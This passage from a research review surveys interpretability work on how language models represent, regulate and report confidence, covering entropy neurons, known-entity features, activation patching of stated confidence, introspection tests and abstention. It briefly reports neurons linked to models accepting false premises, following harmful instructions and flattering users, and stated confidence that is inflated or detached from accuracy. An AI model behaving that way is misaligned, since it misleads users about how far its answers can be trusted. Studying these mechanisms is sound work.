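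An error probe is trained only on labels of right and wrong. In the belief-state experiments, the correct degree of uncertainty is known for every input, and theory predicts the full fractal pattern before anyone looks at the activations. A confound such as sequence length might correlate with average uncertainty, but it would not reproduce that pattern. These experiments are therefore much better evidence about what the activations represent. They are no better as evidence that the model uses what they represent, because they also rely on a probe, in this case a linear map.

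This is very different from uncertainty about facts. The ideal observer of the switch knows exactly how the switch works and is uncertain only about its current position, given the digits so far. A model that doesn't know which city was European City of Culture in 1990 is uncertain because of what its training data contained and what its weights retained. Nobody can calculate the correct belief state for that question. Next-token prediction in Mess3 also requires tracking the hidden state, whereas a model can spread its probability sensibly over Glasgow, York and Liverpool without separately computing the chance that the city it writes is wrong.

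## Do particular neurons and features set a model's confidence?

A probe can find a signal in a model's activations without showing which parts of the model produce it. Researchers have therefore looked for individual neurons, attention heads and features that make answers more or less confident. Switching off one of these parts can show that it has an effect. Establishing what the part does is harder, because it might represent uncertainty, adjust the output distribution for some other reason, or detect that a name is familiar.

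### Entropy neurons

Each of the thousands of neurons in an MLP computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the last layer, most neurons promote some tokens over others. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) described a few neurons in GPT-2 that barely do this, despite their unusually large output weights. They called these entropy neurons because changing their activations altered the entropy of the output more than changing the activations of other neurons did. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons are probably useful to the model.

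Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how the neurons act:

1. GPT-2 Small ends with a vector of 768 numbers, which an output matrix converts into logits for 50,257 tokens. The matrix almost ignores about a dozen directions in this 768-dimensional space. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions, so they add length to the vector without directly favouring any token.
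2. Just before the output matrix, a normalisation step called LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The longer the vector, the larger the divisor.
3. The part of the vector that does affect the logits therefore shrinks, and all the logits shrink by the same factor.

Suppose a model's logits for Glasgow, York and Liverpool are 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron then adds a perpendicular vector 1.73 times as long as the existing one. By Pythagoras, the total length grows by a factor of √(1 + 1.73²) = 2, so normalisation halves the logits. The softmax function turns each logit z into a probability by computing e^z and dividing by the sum over all the options:

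| Logits | Glasgow | York | Liverpool | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.64 bits |
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.20 bits |

Glasgow still ranks first and Liverpool last, but the model is less confident. This is temperature scaling with T = 2, except that the neuron's activation can set a different T at every token.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues ablated one neuron at a time and measured the change in the model's loss, which is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. They then repeated the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor fixed at its original value. This removed much of the effect of ablating six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The divisor accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in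 Pythia and Gemma.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation independently in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced LayerNorm's divisor with a constant throughout GPT-2 and fine-tuned the model to work without it. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss, as the explanation predicts. The model also became overconfident, with its average output entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53 and its calibration error rising from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence, because removing normalisation also changes the inputs to every other part of the model.

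Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token-frequency neurons. When a model has little information about the next token, it can base its prediction on how common each token is in ordinary text. Token-frequency neurons move the output towards or away from this default by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Unlike rescaling, this can change which token is most likely. Ablating such neurons in Pythia 410M affected the loss much less when the researchers held the logits constant along the frequency direction.

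Surprisingly, one of these neurons lowers the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens. This works because Pythia tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the true token frequencies.

### Why regulation need not be representation

A neuron can control a model's confidence without containing any information about whether the model is right. For example, an entropy neuron with the same activation for every input would flatten every output distribution, which might make an overconfident model better calibrated. Ablating it would make the model more confident about everything. But its activation would be the same whether or not the model could answer the question, so it would have no sensitivity to uncertainty.

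Real entropy neurons do vary with the input, but a neuron that represents uncertainty must also be more active when the model is more likely to be wrong. In GPT-2 Small, the strongest entropy neuron slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It was active, for example, when the model wrongly expected "Mes" to continue as "Mesotherapy". Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging. However, flattening every prediction, whether or not it was likely to be wrong, would have the same pattern of effects on the loss. In the example of the three cities, halving the logits raises the loss by 0.26 if the answer is Glasgow and lowers it by 1.74 if the answer is Liverpool.

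On repeated text, the opposite seems to happen. Attention heads called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, which makes the second copy of a passage easy to predict. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated twice in a row. During the second copy, they kept the strongest entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first. The output entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence in mostly correct predictions. Disabling the induction heads made the neuron less active.

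In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found a similar link when models answer questions from a document. Induction heads were more active in answers that the document supported than in fabricated ones, and their activity distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73. Ablating the five strongest induction heads made entropy neurons less active, while ablating random heads made little difference. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the output entropy, while ablating 50 other neurons from the same layer barely changed it. Someone who read high entropy-neuron activation as uncertainty would therefore tend to be most suspicious of answers copied correctly from the document.

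The induction heads still make the model more confident overall, because their support for the right token outweighs the entropy neurons' flattening of the output distribution. The entropy neurons may correct for a tendency to copy too confidently. They would then be responding to a risk of overconfidence, not to the probability that the current answer is wrong. On present evidence, they regulate the output distribution and do not represent uncertainty.

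Entropy neurons also do more than rescale logits. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could repeat the false statement, give the answer it had learned in training, or say something else. Ablating 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 switched 2.5% of the "something else" answers to repeating the false statement, but only 0.4% of the learned answers. Ablating random neurons switched 0.3% of the "something else" answers.

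These effects are small, but rescaling alone could not have caused any of them. The researchers always took the most likely token, and rescaling doesn't change which token that is, so the neurons must also favour some tokens directly. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that fit the other criteria did not have unusually large weights, so the description of entropy neurons in GPT-2 doesn't fully apply to newer models.

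### Features for known and unknown names

Output entropy can also fail to distinguish recall from invention. In *Contrastive Projection* (2026), a model was about equally sure of its next token when giving the heights of the real Mount Cook and the fictional Mount Silverhorn, with entropies of 2.14 and 2.36. But its activations differed between real and fictional names. Those for Tesla contained associations such as alternating current, while those for invented people contained little besides fragments of the name.

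Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that mark this difference. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ

Here b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is the direction of one feature, and aⱼ, which is usually zero, is how active that feature is. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations accurately from few features, without labels for the model's knowledge.

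The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. At the last token of each name, they calculated how often each feature was active on known names and subtracted how often it was active on unknown ones. To find a known-name feature that worked across all four categories, they chose the one whose lowest category score was highest. They chose a feature for unknown names in the same way. The known-name feature responded to "Yellow Submarine" and the unknown-name feature to "Turquoise Submarine".

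Next, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with these features on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often, and led it to invent an answer about a nonexistent player. The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, and the model then declined much less often. They also steered with ten random features at the same strength, an important control because the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

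The model uses these features, but it is less clear that they represent uncertainty. The labels depend on what the model knows, which makes them better than page visits, but known names are also likely to be more familiar. If a question names the person before asking for a particular fact, the activations at the name can't depend on that fact, so the feature could show at most that the model knows something about the person. Familiarity also leaves some differences unexplained. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) finds that models often invent facts about made-up subjects, and that how often depends on the kind of fact requested.

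The steering experiment also has a confound. Later attention heads normally carry facts from the name to the end of the question. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even a familiar one. The model may therefore have declined because it could no longer retrieve the answer. Stimulating area MT in monkeys raised the same problem, because it changed the evidence as well as the confidence. To separate the two effects, researchers could steer with the feature while patching in the normal output of the heads that retrieve facts. If the model still declined, the feature would affect declining independently of recall.

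The same study describes another feature, in Gemma 2B, that is a better candidate for representing uncertainty about a particular answer. It was active just before the model answered, and it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. But it also responded to news reports that the cause of a fire was under investigation or that a patient's condition was undisclosed. It may represent the general idea that something is unknown, and the evidence linking it to the model's own errors is correlational.

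### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They built a more interpretable copy of the model out of features, mapped which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt, and tested the resulting hypotheses by changing features in the original model. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person. Asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". They explain the difference as follows:

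```
chat format      → "can't answer" features → decline
unfamiliar name  → "can't answer" features
familiar name    ⊣ "can't answer" features     (⊣ means "suppresses")
```

The "can't answer" features seem to be on by default when a user asks the model a question. The model answers only if features for known names or answers suppress them. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the suppressing features on the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the suppressing features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

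This mechanism also suggests how a model might invent an answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Some of the features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers weakened these features substantially, the model eventually declined to answer. On this account, the name was familiar enough to turn off the default of declining, but the model didn't have the fact, so it produced a plausible guess.

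Questions like the one about Karpathy can separate familiarity from knowledge. The features were correct if they represent familiarity and wrong if they represent having the answer, though their weaker activity fits either reading. Familiarity is the safer description for now, but many questions about the same familiar person, some that the model can answer and some that it can't, would be more informative than one error.

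Unexpectedly, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the interesting effects required interventions much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist and do not estimate how common the mechanisms are.

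Recent models still make errors of this kind. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna said they recognised a specific person for 14 to 20% of made-up names, compared with about 5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Such false familiarity could turn off a default tendency to decline, but these tests did not examine the models' internals.

### Neurons and circuits that predict invented answers

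Another approach looks for the few neurons that best predict a model's errors. *H-Neurons* (2025) found such neurons, and amplifying them made models more willing to accept false premises, follow harmful instructions and tell users what they wanted to hear. The paper concludes that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply. If so, they would predict invented answers because a compliant model tries to answer everything, even if the neurons carry no estimate of whether an answer is right.

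Two attempts to replicate this work reached different results on whether the neurons affect accuracy. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) switched them off in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that the rate of invented answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found larger changes in accuracy than with random neurons. It also found that the selected neurons were samples from larger groups that vary together, and that no neuron was selected for all three question sets. Redundancy might explain the different results, since the first replication switched off fewer than 0.1% of the MLP neurons and others could have had the same effect. Either way, there is little reason to think that a few special neurons produce invented answers.

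*Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) identifies attention heads that may lead models to abandon correct answers when asked whether they were right. A model that does so may be uncertain, or it may be complying because it treats the question as a hint that the user disagrees. Suppressing the heads would make it keep its answer in either case, so this intervention can't distinguish uncertainty from compliance.

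The broadest search so far, by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, covers ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers defined a margin as the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer minus the highest logit among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. The researchers then trained an adjustable gate on every attention head and MLP, and found that about 5% of these components in a typical model clearly influenced the margin. In their account, early layers build up a commitment to answering, and later layers counteract it too weakly.

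The unanswerable questions were about unknowable matters or relied on a document that was missing or unhelpful, so a component could detect them without any information about what the model itself knows. The names of the two groups of components can also mislead. Training rewarded a high margin on answerable questions and a low one on unanswerable ones. A head that pushed towards abstaining only on unanswerable questions would help with this, so its gate would stay open and the method would class it as promoting commitment. The components classed as promoting abstention are those whose removal makes the margin better at separating the two kinds of question, so their weakness doesn't show that the models had a useful signal of doubt and failed to act on it.

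## Where does a model's stated confidence come from?

The neurons and features described so far affect which token a model writes next, or whether it answers at all. To express verbal confidence, a model must also rate an answer it has already given. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses five kinds of intervention to look for the source of that rating. Each supports a different conclusion, and none would be convincing alone.

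### On request or in advance?

A model may compute its confidence only when someone asks for it, using the question and its answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this the just-in-time hypothesis. Or it may evaluate its answer as soon as it finishes it, store the result in its activations, and retrieve that result when asked. They call this cached retrieval.

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers. The model first answered trivia questions. A second prompt then showed it each question with its own answer, and asked it to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each rating began with a different token, so the researchers could read the model's choice from a single prediction:

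```
question → answer → newline → instructions → final colon → rating
```

The newline after the answer is a good place to test the hypotheses. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at the newline cannot depend on the later request for confidence. If the model computes its confidence only on request, the newline should hold no confidence signal for later tokens to use. The last token of the answer also precedes the request, but its state has to identify the answer as well, so any effect there is harder to interpret.

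In this experiment, Gemma was rereading its answers, whereas in ordinary answering it writes them. A transformer computes the same activations for a text whether it reads or writes it, but only if everything before that text is also the same. Here the preceding text differed. The original prompt began with instructions about confidence, while the second began with a line introducing a question and the model's earlier answer. That line doesn't include a request for a rating, but it may suggest that a question about the answer is coming. The results therefore show what the model computes when it rereads an answer before anyone requests a rating. It probably computes much the same thing when it first writes the answer.

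### Steering

To make a steering vector, the researchers took the average activations over 25 trials rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average over 25 trials rated "No chance". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the vector does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled it to 3% of the residual stream's norm, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added it at one position and one layer at a time.

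Adding the vector at the newline raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effects peaked in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at two control positions, the token just after the newline and an earlier colon within the instructions.

Both hypotheses predict that steering will have an effect at the final colon, because the model produces the rating directly from the state there. Only cached retrieval predicts an effect at the newline, and it predicts this effect in earlier layers than the one at the colon, since the model must form the signal before it can retrieve it. But steering shows only that shifting the state in a certain direction changes the rating. In an ordinary run, the rating could still depend mostly on something else.

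### Patching and sufficiency

A state is sufficient for a behaviour if restoring that state alone brings the behaviour back. To test this, the researchers first removed the model's information about its answer. They replaced the input vector of every answer token with an average over 100 other trials, then ran the model on 200 questions where its confidence had been high. The ratings fell to the lowest class. The researchers next ran the corrupted prompt again, but inserted the original, uncorrupted state at a single position and layer. They measured how much of the loss this repaired:

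recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered almost nothing (−1.4%). If corruption had lowered a rating from 85% to 5%, restoring the newline would raise it to about 24%. So the newline is sufficient for part of the rating. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, as expected, because almost no computation remains after that point.

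This result also has a simpler explanation. The corrupted prompt contains no intelligible answer, so patching in a state that encoded only whether a sensible answer was present would also raise the rating. The researchers patched only high-confidence trials, so the experiment cannot distinguish that kind of state from a graded signal.

### Ablation and necessity

A state is necessary if removing it impairs the behaviour. The researchers replaced the newline's state with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes information specific to the question. This partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25, while doing the same to the next token had no effect. Replacing the final colon's state began to disrupt the ratings after layer 30.

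Partial disruption could mean that other positions carry the same information, or that the newline's other layers compensate for the one the researchers replaced. It is also unclear whether the disruption came from losing a confidence signal. That loss should make the ratings worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but the researchers didn't measure this. They measured how often the rating changed and how strongly the model preferred its original rating.

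### Swapping confidence between questions

The newline might hold a summary of the answer, which the model then evaluates at later tokens. Steering, patching and ablation would all disturb this summary and change the ratings, even if the newline held no confidence. To test this possibility, the researchers ran a swap experiment. They inserted the newline's state from one trial (the donor) into another (the recipient), leaving the recipient's question and answer unchanged.

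The researchers used 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence trials as recipients, and paired each with a donor trial of either kind. Inserting a state from any other trial might disrupt the model, so they used swaps between trials with similar confidence ratings as controls. They also matched donors and recipients for question and answer length.

Low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence recipients, and high-confidence donors raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. These shifts were larger than those in the control swaps and peaked at layer 26. Swapping the state of the next token produced no such pattern. If the donor's question was about a river and the recipient's about a film, a summary of the river answer would not be expected to lower the film answer's rating rather than raise it, whereas a stored low rating would. This is the strongest evidence that the newline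 holds something like confidence, because the result depends on whether the donor's rating was higher or lower than the recipient's, and not just on a state having been swapped in.

### Tracing the route

Attention blocking tests how information travels between positions. The researchers set the attention from a later position to an earlier one to zero, so that the later position could no longer receive information directly from the earlier one, and counted how many ratings changed. They did this with the long prompt and with a short one that asked for a single digit from 0 to 9.

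| Blocked route | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reads the token after the newline (control) | about 10% | about 10% |
| Final colon reads the question and answer | about 10% | about 10% |
| Final colon reads the newline | about 21% | no effect |
| Newline reads the answer | about 20% | not reported |
| All later tokens read the newline | not reported | 20% |
| All later tokens read the answer | not reported | 70% |
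| All later tokens except the newline read the answer | not reported | 40% |

With the short prompt, the final colon gets information from the newline and apparently not directly from the question and answer, since cutting the colon off from both changed no more ratings than the control did. Information passes from the answer to the newline at layers 22 to 28, then from the newline to the colon at layers 30 to 36.

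In the long prompt, more than a hundred tokens lie between the newline and the final colon. The researchers suggest that information from the newline reaches the colon through some of these tokens, which would explain why blocking the direct route had no effect. The 20% in the fifth row supports this explanation.

The last row suggests that the newline isn't the only source of the stated confidence. When the newline could still read the answer but no later token could, 40% of the ratings changed. Some tokens after the newline, which include the request itself, therefore seem to take information directly from the answer. The experiments rule out the model computing its confidence entirely at the final colon, but it may still compute some of it on request. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway, not the only one.

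### What the newline contains

The stored signal could be no more than a record of how probable the answer's tokens were. To check, the researchers summarised the log-probabilities of those tokens in six ways, including the mean, the minimum and the value for the first token. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in verbal confidence. They then measured how much better a regression could predict the ratings when it also used the activations at the newline:

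R²(unique) = R²(log-probabilities and activations) − R²(log-probabilities)

At layer 40, the activations explained a further 38% of the variance. That figure depends on the regression settings and may be too low, because in another analysis the newline's activations alone explained about 75%.

So verbal confidence is not a readout of these log-probabilities. It could still reflect something else about how the model generated the answer, because all six summaries describe only the tokens the model chose and leave out the probability it gave to other answers. Any additional information in the ratings doesn't make them more accurate than the mean log-probability, which predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for verbal confidence.

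Probes could also decode confidence from the token after the newline and from tokens within the instructions, but steering and patching had no effect there. As with area LIP in monkeys, these positions carry information that the behaviour doesn't seem to depend on.

The researchers also intervened at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. A probe there explained only about 20% of the variance in the ratings, and steering, patching and ablation did not change them. Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for a second-order account, in which confidence comes from evidence partly separate from the evidence behind the answer. The result shows that the model doesn't read its confidence from that position. But the newline can attend to the same question the model used to retrieve its answer, so the answer and the rating may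 still draw on the same knowledge.

### Other models and side effects

The main results held when the researchers asked Gemma for a number from 0 to 100, and when they used questions from BigMath, a mathematics dataset. They also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering had weaker effects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the swaps mainly raised low ratings and did less to lower high ones.

Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, showed the same asymmetry. It rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", and such a strong default may be hard to overcome by changing a single position. Patching the newline restored its confidence, as in Gemma, but ablating the newline had no effect. Probes found information about confidence throughout the written reasoning, with more towards the end, so the model could probably use that information directly at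 the final colon. The newline therefore seems to be only one of several places where reasoning models store information about confidence.

An intervention may also change ratings simply because it puts the model into a state that never occurs naturally. The researchers compared altered and unaltered activations by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. For 90% of pairs of unaltered activations at the newline, the similarity was between 0.998 and 1.000. Patching, ablation and the weaker steering stayed within that range, but the stronger steering gave similarities of 0.992 to 0.994. The paper nevertheless describes all the shifts as well within the natural range.

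Steering moved the state at the control position about as far without changing the ratings, which is a better argument against a general disturbance. The published check also omits the swaps, where a donor's state is natural in itself but may not fit the surrounding text.

### What the swap leaves open

A swap transfers whatever sets the model's rating, which may not be an estimate of correctness. High-confidence donors presumably have more correct answers than low-confidence ones, and probably more questions about familiar things. The researchers matched length but not topic or familiarity, so a stored signal that the subject was well known could produce the same results. A readiness to stand by the answer could also produce them, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) favours this explanation.

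Some evidence suggests that models represent the accuracy of their answers separately from the confidence they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the activations that tracks accuracy and another, nearly perpendicular to it, that tracks stated confidence. Steering along the confidence direction changes the stated number, so an experimenter can control stated confidence without using the best available signal of correctness. This does not show that stated confidence is independent of accuracy, because perpendicular directions can still carry correlated signals.

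A model may also store a reasonable assessment but distort it when producing the stated rating, so that the number is too high. Zhao and colleagues traced inflated ratings in two models with 3 billion parameters to a small set of components in the middle and late layers. More than 80% of these components were the same across datasets, which suggests a general tendency to give high ratings.

New swaps could help settle what the newline represents if researchers compared donors from confident right answers with donors from equally confident wrong ones, matched for familiarity. If both kinds of donor raised the rating equally, the state would determine the report whether or not it was accurate. It could still be a representation of confidence, since a representation can be mistaken. The existing swaps already come close to the test that Harding's misrepresentation condition suggests, because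 a transplanted high-confidence state leads the model to rate a doubtful answer as probably right.

### Detecting errors

A confidence signal is more plausible if the model uses it for more than one purpose. In their work on error correction, Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its earlier answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct, Y or N. The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. They measured this ability by

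d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. Gemma's was 1.67, so it recognised some of its errors despite a strong tendency to say yes.

Among the wrong answers, the log-probabilities barely predicted which ones the model would reject, while its earlier verbal confidence predicted this with an AUROC of at least 0.70. A probe at the newline, which comes before the request to check the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.96. The probe's score also had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly the model later preferred Y over N.

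The researchers then repeated the patching experiment on 1,000 questions. Corrupting the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89, a recovery of 74%. In Qwen 2.5 7B the recovery was about 70%. This adds to the earlier patching result because d′ compares right answers with wrong ones, so restoring a state that only made the model more willing to say yes would not bring it back. But this experiment did not include a swap, so it does not rule out that the newline carries a summary of the answer. The model could have used such a summary at later tokens to check the answer against the question, and d′ would also have recovered.

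In the ablation experiments, however, removing the newline's state alone had almost no effect on error detection. Removing the state at the last answer token greatly impaired error detection in the early and middle layers, though this may be because the model had lost information about the answer it was checking. By layer 27, d′ after that ablation had recovered to 0.82, but removing the newline's state as well reduced it to 0.31. The two positions seem to hold overlapping information, so either can partly replace the other. The newline is therefore sufficient for much of the behaviour but not necessary, and ablating it alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that it played no part.

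Gemma makes the same assessment of answers it didn't write. The researchers also had GPT-4o write wrong answers and presented them to Gemma as someone else's. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. On the same questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers. These results suggest that at the newline the model judges how well an answer fits the question, whoever wrote it. The higher rate for its own answers doesn't prove that it favours itself, because the wrong answers it gives are ones it already found convincing.

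This judgment also partly carries over to MNLI, a task in which the model must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A probe trained on Gemma's checks of its MNLI answers predicted its checks of trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.93. A probe trained on the trivia checks predicted the MNLI checks with an AUROC of only 0.59, whereas a fully source-invariant signal would transfer well in both directions.

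### Do self-reports depend on internal states?

Researchers have also studied whether models can report on their internal states at all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, which Lindsey calls grounding. This influence must be internal, so the model cannot infer its state from what it has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state. If researchers stimulate a model until it says "love" when asked what it is thinking about, the reply depends on its internal state, but the model may not have recognised that state before answering.

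To test grounding, Lindsey used concept injection, a form of steering. For a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked about dust and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for that word. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions.

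Other researchers have questioned how much such answers show. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the yes/no test could not distinguish introspection from a general shift in output probabilities. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B could not reliably tell an injected thought from a manipulated prompt. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named at most 14% of the concepts correctly. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". In one setting the model also claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it claimed to detect injected thoughts more often. Models may notice that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

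A model may need little self-knowledge even to locate a disturbance in its activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time at the best setting. But a linear probe could locate the injection 37% of the time in the same model before any training, compared with 11% for guessing. A large disturbance spreads through even an untrained network, and confidence in an answer is unlikely to be as easy to detect.

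Whether a model reports a state also depends on how it has learned to answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied injections in Gemma 3 27B, the model from the confidence experiments. Features that respond to the injection suppress features that promote a default answer of "No", much as familiar names suppress Claude's default of declining to answer. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that the model can't access that state.

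Grounding also does not guarantee that a report is specific to the state it describes. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered models along directions for emotional states and found that the models' numerical ratings of those states changed as expected. Yet a rating was often more strongly associated with the probe for a different state than with its own. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models trained to report a signal may rely on other signals that merely correlate with it. Training them on artificially altered values made their reports depend more on the signal itself.

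By Lindsey's criteria, the experiments on Gemma give good evidence that stated confidence is grounded, because swapping an internal state changes the rating while the text stays the same. They are weaker evidence of internality, because the newline gets its information from the written answer, interventions on the state that produced the answer have no effect, and Gemma judges other people's answers in a similar way. Its rating may be an assessment of the finished answer rather than a report of how unsure it was while answering. That assessment would still be confidence in the sense of an estimate that the answer is correct, if it tracks correctness.

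## Do models use confidence to decide whether to answer?

A model that can rate its answers may not use those ratings to decide whether to answer. Abstention (declining to answer) is a convenient test because it resembles the sure bet that experimenters offer monkeys. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues studied abstention in four models. They did most of the behavioural analysis on GPT-4o and the steering on Gemma 3 27B.

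### Confidence and a threshold

They divide the decision into two stages. First the model forms a confidence C that its best answer is right. Then it compares C with a threshold T, and abstains with probability

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − C)/τ)).

The constant τ sets how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated a threshold T of about 77% and a τ of 20 percentage points. A model with these values abstains 73% of the time at 57% confidence, 50% of the time at 77%, and 27% of the time at 97%. The two stages describe the model's behaviour, and the researchers make no claim about which parts of the network carry them out.

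The experiment used 1,000 trivia questions, each with four options, and had four phases:

1. The model chose an option and could not abstain. The researchers computed its log-probability confidence in that option, with temperature scaling fitted on other questions.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth choice. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and told the model to choose 5 if no option was clearly correct. In fact, every question had a correct option.
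3. Gemma answered 500 questions in the same format while the researchers steered it.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below T%, with T ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

The first phase is needed because any probability a model gives to choice 5 reduces the total left for the other options, so confidence measured in the second phase would partly reflect the decision it was supposed to predict.

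### What predicts abstention?

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase. In the second, it abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong, so 69.1% of the answers it gave were correct. If those answers had not changed since the first phase, it had previously been right on about 60% of the questions it now declined ((63.7 − 30.0)/56.6), so these were harder than the ones it answered, but not by much.

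The researchers used logistic regression to predict abstention from first-phase confidence and three other variables: how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely text retrieved from Wikipedia matched the question, and ten numbers summarising the question's embedding. A one-standard-deviation increase in confidence was associated with a change of 0.99 in the log odds of abstaining, about ten times the change associated with any other variable. Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen models.

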